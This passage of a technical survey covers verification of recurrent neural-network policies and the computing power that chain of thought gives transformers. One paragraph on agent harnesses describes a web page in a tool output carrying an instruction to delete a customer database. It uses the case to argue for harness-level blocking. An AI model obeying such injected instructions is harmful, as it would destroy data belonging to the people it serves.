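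Each unrolling also has to carry later observations to the layer that uses them, and Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. "Input on Start" multiplies every observation by the input weights in the first layer and carries the results forward, which takes 16 numbers per observation in the pendulum policy. "Input on Demand" carries the raw observation, an angle and a speed, and multiplies it by the weights in the layer that uses it. At eight steps, the first method produced 11,130 variables and took between 240 and 693 seconds per query, while the second produced 4,970 variables and took about 0.7 seconds, even though both networks compute the same function.

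Hosseini and Lomuscio removed the repeated copies. Their recursive encoding keeps the hidden state from the previous step as a variable and defines the new state from it, so each extra step needs only one more copy of the network. Eight steps need eight copies instead of 36. Hosseini and colleagues later proved that the number of variables in this kind of encoding grows linearly with the number of steps. The solver's running time can still grow exponentially, because every step adds binary variables.

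### Bound propagation through time

Bound propagation avoids the search over cases. Hosseini and colleagues start with a box, which is a lower and an upper limit for each number in the environment's state and the policy's memory. They push this box through the policy and the environment to get a box for the next step, and repeat until they reach the step that the property is about. If everything in the last box satisfies the property, they have proved it. Each step takes the same amount of computation, however many steps there are.

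The price is looseness. In Hosseini and colleagues' two-input network, separate ranges for y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) put y₁ − y₂ between −2 and 1 at every step, and the network adds this difference to the previous z:

| Step | Range of y₁ − y₂ + previous z | Computed range of z | True value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

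Treating y₁ and y₂ as independent adds an error at every step, and the recurrence carries the earlier errors forward at full size. If the network halved the old z before adding to it, the upper limits would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always below 2, and the method could prove z ≤ 2 for any number of steps.

Even when the effect of old inputs fades, the computed bounds can keep growing. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a memory of two numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each step rotates the point by 45 degrees about the origin, shrinks its distance from the origin to about 85%, and adds an input of size at most ε. The point can never get further than about 4.7ε from the origin, but the computed box reaches 13ε in each direction after ten steps and about 22,700ε after fifty. A square turned by 45 degrees fits only inside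 an upright square about 1.41 times as wide, and 1.41 × 0.85 is 1.2, so the box grows by about 20% per step.

Boxes work much better when the network multiplies each number in its memory by a separate nonnegative factor, as the state-space model Mamba does. Xie and Alanwar prove that the recurrence then adds no looseness beyond what arises in computing each step's factors and inputs.

They also trained small networks to classify film reviews and measured how far a word's vector could move before interval bounds could no longer prove that the classification stayed the same. In LSTMs and GRUs, two common recurrent designs, this distance was thousands of times smaller for a word 16 steps from the end than for the last word, and at 128 steps the bounds gave no guarantee. In Mamba, the distance was larger for earlier words because they affected the result less. How useful bound propagation is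 over many steps therefore depends on how the policy updates its memory as well as on how large that memory is.

### Combining bounds with exact solving

Even loose bounds can make the exact problem smaller. If the bounds on a ReLU's input rule out negative values, then y = x, and if they rule out positive values, then y = 0, so in both cases the solver needs no binary variable for that unit. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting. It loses no precision because the bounds are guaranteed.

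In the two-input network, bound propagation shows that x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2. So y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂, and the update becomes

zₜ = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − x₁ − x₂ + zₜ₋₁)

Over three steps, this reduces the binary variables from nine to six and their possible combinations from 512 to 64. Only two cases then matter at each step. If x₂ is at least x₁, the inner maximum is x₂ − x₁, the two x₂ terms cancel, and the amount added to z is −2x₁. If x₂ is smaller than x₁, the inner maximum is 0 and the amount added is −x₁ − x₂. Neither amount can be positive, so z, which starts at 0, stays at 0.

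The difficult units are ReLUs whose input range crosses zero. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, handle some of them by splitting the range at zero and checking each half separately. The split ReLU is exactly linear in each half, and the tighter bounds carry forward to every later step. Splitting every such unit would be infeasible, so they rank the units by estimated influence on the result and consider only the top five for splitting.

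They tried this on image classifiers that read each picture as a sequence. For ReLU networks with 64 units, splitting produced a proof where ordinary bounds failed in 32 of 50 cases at eight steps, but in only 12 of 50 at 32 steps. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error when the error has had more steps to build up. Allowing more splits might produce more proofs, but in the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially.

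### Ten steps of a lunar landing

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three generations of exact methods on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land between two flags. The policy has two 32-unit recurrent layers. It receives the craft's position, its angle and whether each leg touches the ground, then chooses to fire the main engine, fire one of two side engines, or do nothing. Wind makes the next state uncertain. The property to verify is that the craft tilts by less than a given angle after t steps.

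Each query had a limit of 10,000 seconds on a workstation with a 16-core processor. These are the times in seconds for the tightest angle, π/30 radians or 6 degrees:

| Steps | 2019 unrolling | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
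| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The recursive encoding accounts for most of the improvement. At five steps it was already about 110 times faster than the 2019 method, and adding bounds and adaptive splitting cut the remaining time by only a third. These additions helped more at ten steps, where they made the recursive encoding 3.5 to 4 times faster across the three angles tested. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain at larger time steps as around an order of magnitude, which is more than their timings support.

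Bound propagation alone settled the first three steps at this angle almost instantly but was inconclusive after that. In the timings for three steps, it settled the 6-degree limit but apparently not the looser limits of 9 and 18 degrees, which is puzzling because a proof of the first also proves the others.

Every method's running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. The newest method's time rose by about 50% per step between five and ten steps. If that rate continued, it would reach the 10,000-second limit at about 18 steps. Hosseini and colleagues again found almost exponential growth in another test, with two or four agents whose policies had two layers of eight units. A proof for ten steps also does not cover the eleventh, so proving a property with no time limit requires a different kind of argument.

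### Why these problems were small enough

The Lunar Lander policy has 64 recurrent units, so ten steps require at most 640 binary variables for its memory, plus those for the environment. The memory variables can have up to 2⁶⁴⁰ combinations of values, but the solver can rule out many of them at once, and bounds fix some of the variables in advance. A policy with thousands of units would need more binary variables for one step than this one needs for ten.

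The exact encoding also requires every function to be piecewise linear, which includes ReLUs and choosing the action with the highest score. Because the smooth activation functions in an LSTM and the softmax in a transformer aren't piecewise linear, a verifier has to approximate them and account for the error. Unrolling a transformer over a long trace is also difficult because each new copy processes a longer context than the one before.

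Finally, the verifier had a complete description of the environment. It could write the lander's motion as inequalities and treat the wind as an unknown within a stated range, so the solver could search for the worst wind at each step. A language model agent that searches the web or talks to a user has no such equations for its environment. Its verifier would have to allow any web page or reply, or assume limits on them, in which case any proof would depend on those limits being right.

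## Proofs with no time limit: invariants, repeated states and extracted automata

Properties such as "the pole never falls" and "the agent eventually finishes" have no time limit, so a verifier can't settle them just by adding more copies of the network. Hosseini and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable.

Their proof uses a system that contains almost nothing except a recurrent network. The agent observes the environment's whole state, and the environment's next state is the agent's last action, so the network's input at each step is its own previous output. Earlier work had shown that recurrent networks can simulate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with unlimited memory. Deciding whether the network's first output ever rises above a given threshold can therefore be equivalent to deciding whether a program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

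This construction needs exact arithmetic, because the network must store unlimited information in the digits of a few numbers. Deployed networks round their values, so they have finitely many states, and if the environment is also finite, an exhaustive search would settle any LTL property. But even a 16-unit controller can have far too many states to search. The obstacle for real controllers is therefore the amount of computation required, as it is for a language model with a bounded context window and a harness with limited storage.

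Partial methods succeed because many systems behave as they do for a simple reason that a search can find. What to search for depends on the claim. In this table, φ is a condition on a single state:

| Claim | Evidence that proves it | Evidence that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | An inductive invariant in which φ holds everywhere | A finite run that breaks φ |
| Eventually φ | A deadline by which every run reaches φ | A loop that avoids φ, or an invariant in which φ holds nowhere |

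Unrolling can find the finite run and the deadline. Invariants and loops need methods of their own.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no transition leaves. If φ holds throughout the set, it holds at every step of every run. The verifier only has to check one step from each state in the set, however long the runs are.

Jacoby and colleagues apply this to their network whose memory is a single number, hₜ = max(0, xₜ + hₜ₋₁), with inputs between −3 and 3. The candidate invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1), where m is the memory at the start of step t. At step 1 both sides are 0. If the bound holds at step t, the new memory is at most 3 + 3(t − 1) = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1.

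To use the invariant, they cut the recurrent connection, treat m as an ordinary input that obeys the bound, and add t as an input. The resulting feed-forward network has one more node than the original, regardless of the number of steps. An ordinary verifier can then confirm that the output stays below 16 for every t up to 5.

The bound has the form α(t − 1), and the method searches for α. If α is too small, the one-step check fails. If it is too large, the invariant holds but is too weak to prove the property. With one memory unit, binary search finds a good value. Units that feed each other are harder. In one of the paper's examples, a unit computes max(0, m₁ + m₂ − x) and stores the result as the new m₁. A bound of 8 per step on m₁ passes the check if m₂ is always 0, but m₂ can be positive. With a bound of 2 per step on m₂, the new m₁ could be as large as 3 + 8(t − 1) + 2(t − 1), which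 exceeds 8t from the fourth step on, so the bound on m₁ has to change too. Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver to choose all the α values in a layer together.

On a small speaker-recognition network, their tool answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while the 2019 unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. They then tested six networks of about 220 neurons each, with two to eight memory units in a recurrent layer, to see whether a slight change to the input could make the network choose the runner-up speaker. The tool proved that it couldn't in 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%), with a median time of 5.39 seconds, and was inconclusive on the rest. It proved fewer queries at larger numbers of steps, because the linear bounds keep rising while the true values mostly don't. A bound that rises with the number of steps also can't show that an output stays below a fixed limit forever,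 so most of the method's proofs still cover only a limited number of steps.

Hosseini and colleagues use two searches for invariants that don't depend on t. The minimal search starts from the permitted starting states and repeatedly adds whatever the system can reach in one more step. When a step adds nothing new, the collected set is the smallest invariant. The maximal search starts from all states and computes the set of states the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. These sets never grow, so once φ holds throughout one of them, it holds from that step onwards. The minimal search has already checked the earlier steps.

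They tested this on Cart Pole, in which a policy receives the position of a cart and the angle of a pole balanced on it, and pushes the cart left or right. The property required that the pole's angle never exceed a limit and that the cart never move more than 1 unit from the centre. They used four angle limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, and searched up to nine steps deep.

- For a policy with two layers of 16 units, the search proved all four properties in under 12 seconds each.
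- For a policy with one layer of 16 units, it refuted all four in under 3 seconds each.
- For a policy with one layer of 32 units, it found an invariant for the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds but reached the 10,000-second timeout at 6 and 18 degrees.

A proof for 4.5 degrees also covers the looser limits, so the timeouts are not evidence against the policy. The 32-unit policy has as many units as the easily verified two-layer policy, which suggests that difficulty depends heavily on a network's layout and what it has learned. Like the bounded proofs, these results hold for a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion.

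### Invariants over a context

Neither search works well on an agent whose state is its context. If the context only grows, every step of the minimal search produces contexts longer than any before, so the search can't close unless every run stops. A bounded window makes the number of contexts finite, but a tool that may return any text can fill the window with any text, so the maximal search can't shrink the set of possible contexts below the set of all full windows. Jacoby and colleagues' construction doesn't work well here either, because it replaces a memory of fixed size with a fixed number of inputs.

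A developer can still write an invariant by hand. Suppose the harness inspects every message from the model, a tool or the user before appending it, and rejects any that contains a 16-digit card number. Let I be the set of contexts in which no message contains such a number. The starting prompt is in I if the harness inspects it too. Each step keeps the existing messages and adds one that passed inspection, so if the current context is in I, the next one is as well. Therefore, no message in the context will ever contain a card number, however long the agent runs and whatever model it uses.

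The proof uses no facts about the network, but it does depend on details of the harness. A card number split across two consecutive messages would pass a check on each message, so proving that the whole text contains no card number requires a check across the join. If the harness replaces old messages with a summary, it must check the summary too. Cutting text from the start of the window preserves this invariant but could break a different one, such as "every tool output sits between an opening and a closing marker". With these precautions, the argument works for any condition that a program can test one message at a time. For example, it can guarantee that every command the harness has run is on an approved list.

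Let J be the set of contexts after which the model will not output a command to delete the customer database. A developer would want J to be an invariant, but there is no reason to expect it to be one, because the next tool output might be a web page that contains an instruction to delete the database. To prove that no such page can take the agent out of J, a verifier would have to predict the network's response to every possible page. If the model samples from its full distribution, J is empty, because the command has a nonzero probability after every context. In that case, any guarantee has to come from a harness that blocks the command.

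### Runs that return to an earlier state

A lasso is a run that returns to a state it has already visited and can therefore repeat the same loop forever. A lasso that never meets the goal disproves the claim that every run eventually meets it. Hosseini and colleagues search for such a lasso by following all the runs that have not yet met the goal and checking at each step for a repeated state.

Their algorithm as printed can report a lasso that no run follows. It reports one whenever a state that is possible at one step was also possible at an earlier step, even if different runs reach that state. Suppose a system can start in state a or state b, a leads to b, and b leads to the goal. State b is possible at steps 0 and 1, so the algorithm reports a lasso, but every run reaches the goal within two steps. A correct check must require a single run to visit the same state twice. A mixed-integer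 program can express this by setting the variables for two steps of that run equal. Refutations from the search are reliable only if the implementation enforces this requirement.

The test case was Pendulum, in which the policy applies torque to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. The property required the free end to eventually reach a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is upright and ε ranged from 0.15 down to 0.01. With a search depth of 20 steps, bound propagation settled none of the 12 queries. It can't find lassos, because over-approximated sets may overlap even when the real runs don't. The exact solver finished every query within minutes on a 10-unit policy, which performed worst of the three. Queries on a 20-unit policy took between 36 and 115 minutes, and three of the four on a policy with two layers of 10 units timed out.

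A system with real-valued states may also never repeat a state exactly. For example, a pendulum whose swings keep shrinking never reaches the top, but it never returns to exactly the same state either. An invariant, such as the set of all states with too little energy to reach the top, could refute the claim that the pendulum gets there.

If an agent's context only grows, it never repeats, so the run has no lasso. The agent may run the same failing command 40 times, but its context then holds 40 copies of the error message, and the model may respond differently to the next copy. A bounded window makes exact repeats possible. Suppose the model decodes greedily with a window of 1,000 tokens and drops the oldest token for each new one. If the command and its error message take 50 tokens together, then after 21 identical rounds the window holds exactly what it held 50 tokens earlier. If the tool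 is also in the same state as before, the agent will repeat this round forever.

Small details of the harness can prevent a state from repeating. If error messages include the time, no two rounds are identical. If the harness counts retries, the count is part of the state, so the state never repeats while the count is rising. A cap on such a count, for example at most 500 model calls, guarantees that the agent stops rather than looping forever.

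When an agent samples its outputs, a lasso shows only that an endless run is possible. If the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the loop on each round, the probability that it is still there after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero. "Every run finishes" is therefore false, but the agent may still finish with probability 1. For a language model agent, the probability of staying in the loop for 100 rounds (about 37% here) is more useful than knowing that a lasso exists.

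### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Invariant and lasso methods analyse the network directly. Another method is to extract a small automaton that behaves like the network and analyse the automaton instead. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string should be accepted. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton and asks for a string on which that automaton is wrong. The network's classification of a string answers a membership query, but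 nobody knows a practical way to answer equivalence queries exactly.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton. They divide the network's hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state, starting with a single region. They explore this rough automaton and the one proposed by L* side by side. When the two conflict, they run the network on the strings concerned. If L*'s automaton was wrong, they give L* the string as a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and start the comparison again. The process ends when the two automata agree.

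Every counterexample found in this way is a real disagreement with the network, but when the two automata agree at the end, they may both be wrong about the same strings. Weiss and colleagues state that convergence does not prove equivalence to the network, and in one of their experiments the process stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. A property proved on the extracted automaton is therefore only a conjecture about the network.

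The method is very good at finding faults. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the extraction found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. On networks trained to imitate small random automata, the extraction recovered the target language exactly in 36 of 54 cases.

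An older method, from 1996, cuts the range of every hidden unit into q intervals, which gives q^d regions for d units. Even with q = 2, a network with 50 hidden units has 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method, it often produced more than 60,000 states without completing an automaton in 1,000 seconds. Their method adds regions only where it finds a conflict, so the computation it needs depends on how complicated the network's behaviour is. Even so, for the email network, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that did hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement timed out.

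### Automata extracted from policies

A policy needs an automaton that outputs actions. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract a finite-state controller. The controller picks an action from the current observation and memory node, then moves to another node. To get the nodes, they insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This allows up to 3^B memory nodes, which is 27 for B = 3 and about 3.5 billion for B = 20. They run the policy and keep only the nodes it visits.

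The environment in this work is a model with known transition probabilities, and the agent sees only part of it. Combining it with the controller gives a Markov chain, for which the model checker PRISM computes the exact probability that the property holds. If that probability is too low, the procedure checks the critical decisions. If the controller makes them almost at random, the procedure trains the network further. Otherwise it gives the controller more memory. On a navigation task with 160,000 states, a nine-node controller had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle, and the whole procedure took about 2.3 hours.

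*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) avoids the exponential number of nodes. Its extraction network learns which memory node to move to and has one output for each, so the user sets the number of nodes directly. Three nodes were enough on seven models with up to 520,000 states. On the largest, a drone model, the extracted controller reached its goal with a verified probability of 0.58, compared with 0.61 for the original network in simulation and 0.40 for a controller from a leading planning tool. The loss from extraction was larger when a single controller had to handle thousands of variants of an environment. In one such case, an extraction network without the rounding step matched the original policy, so the loss came from the small memory.

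These probabilities are exact for the controller and the environment model. They don't bound the behaviour of the neural network, which may act differently in situations that the sampled runs never reached. Deploying the controller instead of the network avoids this problem. That is sensible for a drone on a grid, but a controller with three memory nodes can't replace a language model that writes software.

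### Attempts on transformers

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, extracted automata from small BERT-style encoder transformers that classify strings. These transformers read the whole string at once, so they have no state that changes from token to token. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's answers and final internal vector, then ran the L* method on that network.

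For languages that the transformer had learned perfectly, such as strings without "000", the automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string. For binary numbers divisible by 3, which the transformer failed to learn, agreement was 69%, and the automaton had around 30 states, although fewer than 10 are enough to recognize the language. For parity, the recurrent imitation agreed with the transformer on only 50% of strings, yet the automaton extracted from the imitation agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. The automaton can't have reached that rate by copying the imitation faithfully, so high agreement is weak evidence that the two-stage method has recovered what the transformer computes.

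L* is much harder to apply to a language model because it has to examine every symbol of the alphabet in every state. For 30 states and two symbols, that takes 60 checks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes at least 3 million, each requiring a run of the model. The automaton would also need far more than 30 states, and for some transformers any exactly equivalent automaton is vastly larger than the network.

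### Estimating how many memories lead to a bad action

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a method that estimates a proportion instead of giving an exact proof. Suppose a robot stands next to an obstacle. Whether it moves into the obstacle depends on its hidden state, which depends on how it got there. RNN-ProVe estimates the share of possible hidden states at that position for which the policy moves the robot into the obstacle. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

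A box around the hidden states would include many that no history can produce. RNN-ProVe tries to exclude these in three stages:

1. During training, it records which hidden states occur at each position.
2. It trains a classifier to tell hidden states that can occur at a position from those that can't.
3. It draws hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many make the policy choose the bad action.

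The guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth". The margin ε is the sum of the classifier's measured error, an allowance for the uncertainty in that measurement, and a sampling error e. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, the number of accepted samples must be at least

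N ≥ ln(2/δₑ) / (2e²)

where δₑ is the permitted chance that the sampling part fails. For e = 0.02 and δₑ = 0.0005, N is about 10,400. For an e of one in a million, it would be about 4 trillion, so the method is unsuited to very rare failures.

In the single-agent experiments, a robot with a memory of 4 to 12 units had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The comparison method uses the same classifier but bounds the proportion by linear relaxation instead of sampling:

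| Grid | RNN-ProVe, 1 million samples | Comparison method | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.79% in 0.02 s | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% |

The last column shows how much impossible hidden states distort the result. The stated margins are too optimistic because they add the classifier's error rate unadjusted, although the method computes its proportion among accepted samples only. On the largest grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of its test cases and accepted 12.7% of the samples. If it was wrong equally often on the samples, up to 13% of the accepted hidden states could be impossible, compared with a stated margin of 2.61%. On the two smaller grids, the classifier was wrong in at most 0.03% of cases, so the problem is minor there. The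 proportion also gives every accepted hidden state equal weight, however rarely it occurs, so 13% is not the chance of a collision on a typical run.

The sampling stage fails when the hidden state is a context. On these three grids, roughly one random hidden state in eight or nine passed the classifier. If each token has about 10 sensible successors, only about one random million-token context in 10^4,000,000 would be plausible text, so a tester would have to obtain contexts by running the agent. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to independent runs, but the result covers only the users, tools and web pages in the test, and an attacker can choose others.

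## What chain of thought adds to a transformer's computing power

A recurrent policy updates its hidden state once per observation. A language model can write thousands of intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it acts, and it reads each one before producing the next. This lets a transformer solve problems that it probably can't solve in a single pass. If the chain's length is unlimited, questions about the model can also become undecidable.

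### The limits of a single pass

A transformer processes the tokens in its context in parallel, so a model with 60 layers performs 60 rounds of computation whether its prompt has ten tokens or a million. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how researchers turn this observation into a proof by replacing each part of a layer with a small circuit and connecting the circuits of successive layers. The whole circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. Averaging over many positions requires majority gates, which puts the transformer in TC0.

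This result assumes that each number inside the model has on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to number the positions (20 bits can distinguish a million of them). With a fixed number of bits, the model can solve only problems in AC0, the class that constant-depth circuits can solve without majority gates.

Many step-by-step problems seem to lie outside TC0. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of swaps. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each order, can do this, but the problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs each. NC1 lies between TC0 and L. Nobody has proved that NC1, or even P, is larger than TC0, so the claim that a transformer can't track the cups in one pass rests on a conjecture.

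### Parity, one bit at a time

The parity of a bit string is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s. An automaton with two states computes it by starting in "even", switching at every 1 and staying put at every 0. Suppose a model reads 1011 and then writes the running parity for each bit:

| Token written | Previous parity | Input bit | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | even | 1 | odd |
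| 2nd | odd | 0 | odd |
| 3rd | odd | 1 | even |
| 4th | even | 1 | odd |

To write each token, the model needs only the previous token and one bit of the input. The chain of thought is therefore a list of the automaton's states. Each pass is no deeper than it would be without a chain of thought, but it starts from the result of the previous pass, so n tokens give n sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by writing out its states. For an input of length n, the transformer writes n states and then one more token to accept or reject. The hard part is fetching the right input bit at each step. Attention computes averages, so a count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20. To cancel the denominator, they form the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and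 scale it to length 1, so that only the ratio of x to y matters. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) then give the same vector. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 only if their counts are equal, so a query for position 3 matches the key for position 3 better than any other key.

A chain like this also suits a proof by induction. If the model always computes the next state correctly from the previous state and the current bit, every state in the chain is correct, however long the input. A verifier would still have to prove that the model computes each step correctly in contexts of every length.

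Parity shows how a chain of thought works but not the computing power it adds, because a TC0 circuit can compute parity by counting the 1s. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) points out that some theoretical transformers compute parity in one pass, yet real ones consistently fail to learn it on long inputs. Flipping any bit flips the answer, and training rarely finds the finely tuned weights that such a sensitive function needs. By contrast, a chain of thought lets a transformer solve the five-cups problem, which no choice of weights can do in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1.

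### How power grows with the number of tokens

Let n be the length of the input and t the number of intermediate tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that t tokens are enough for a transformer to simulate t steps of any Turing machine, provided t is at most polynomial in n. They also give two upper bounds on the transformer's power. An ordinary algorithm can simulate it in about t + log n memory by storing the t tokens and recomputing everything else. An algorithm can also simulate it in about (n + t)² time by running all n + t passes, since each pass compares a query with at most n + t keys.

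These bounds give most of the results below:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute | Bits per number | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | About log n | Softmax or averaging hard |
| About log n | Only problems in L | About log n | Softmax or averaging hard |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive ones | About log n | Averaging hard for the first part |
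| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | About log n | Averaging hard |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can | Grows without limit | Averaging hard, or softmax with suitable position information |

A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises. The context-sensitive languages are a much larger family, which nondeterministic machines can recognise with memory proportional to the input's length.

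Averaging hard attention is an idealisation that splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest, whereas softmax gives every position some weight. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also let each layer normalise a chosen part of its input, which standard transformers don't do, and in the Turing machine simulation, a position can't attend to itself. The upper limits don't depend on these last two changes.

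For an input of a million tokens, a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought tokens is only about 20. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem for which so few would help. A sharper bound that Kolaitis and Sengupta report explains why. With log n bits per number, models that generate this few tokens stay within TC0, just as they do without any chain of thought. With a quadratic number of tokens, a model can use depth-first search to decide whether one node of a directed graph is reachable from another, a problem thought to lie outside TC0.

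### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a tape of cells, each holding one symbol. A head reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol it just read in a fixed table, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) defines the machine's configuration as its state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head.

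A transformer can't overwrite its context, so it can't keep the tape there directly. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, each token instead records one update, consisting of the new state, the symbol written and the move. Take a machine that starts on the left of the input "aab", replaces each "a" with "x" as it moves right, and turns round at "b":

| Step | Head at cell | Symbol read | Update recorded in the token |
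|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a, from the input | forward, x, right |
| 2 | 2 | a, from the input | forward, x, right |
| 3 | 3 | b, from the input | back, b, left |
| 4 | 2 | x, from step 2 | back, x, left |

To produce the fourth token, the transformer does the following:

1. It adds up the earlier moves. Two to the right and one to the left put the head at cell 2.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was at cell 2, which is step 2.
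3. It retrieves the symbol written then, "x", instead of the original "a".
4. It looks up the state "back" and the symbol "x" in the machine's table, which is stored in the weights.

If the head has never visited a cell, the model reads the input symbol at that position, or a blank if the cell is past the end of the input. Attention does the adding and searching, and a small feed-forward network does the lookup. Each step of the machine takes one token, and the model stores the tape only as a history of changes.

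### Softmax, rounding and summaries

Finding the most recent visit is easy with hard attention but difficult with softmax, which spreads its weight over the whole history. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid the search by simulating a counter machine, which has a finite set of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines are as powerful as Turing machines. Each token names the transition the machine has just made, so the transformer can find a counter's value by counting the tokens of each kind. To compute parity, for example, the machine keeps subtracting 2 from the number of 1s and accepts if it reaches exactly zero. (It accepts strings of even parity.)

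Without position information, this construction can't handle inputs in which order matters, such as palindromes. Adding a suitable encoding of relative positions makes it work for every input. But the number of tokens the construction needs grows exponentially with the number of machine steps, according to a comparison in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026).

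Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to practice. Its internal values are −1, 0 and 1, and it stores positions as binary digits, so rounding does little harm. They calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run it must simulate. Each additional binary digit in a position requires another layer, because the model finds the latest visit by binary search.

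They also analyse models that summarise, as deployed agents do when their context fills up. After a series of updates, the model writes out the machine's whole configuration and continues from that alone. The context it needs then depends on how much tape the machine uses, not on how long the machine runs.

To test this, they trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a backtracking search. After training on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens, a 12-layer model with summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which each took 1 to 9 million tokens. In a separate comparison, a 6-layer model without summaries failed on chains of about 16,000 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, but using 32-bit arithmetic did not, as their theory would suggest.

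### How many tokens a task needs

Amiri and colleagues prove lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought. Computing parity, the middle digit of a product or the median of a list requires a number of tokens at least proportional to the input size. Deciding whether one node of a graph is reachable from another requires on the order of |E| log |V| tokens, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes. The running-parity chain is therefore as short as possible, up to a constant factor.

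The proof for parity assumes unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads a single position. It first fixes a small share of the input bits so that, as the model reads the input, each of its internal vectors depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with the input's length. Fixing a limited number of further bits for each token in the chain then determines that token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the answer is determined while many bits are still free. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer.

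These limits are for the worst case and apply only to transformers with unique hard attention. Other theoretical transformers can compute parity without a chain of thought, so the proof doesn't rule out a shorter chain in a real model. Experiments suggest that real models can skip a few steps. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to write only every k-th running parity, the models succeeded for k up to about 3.

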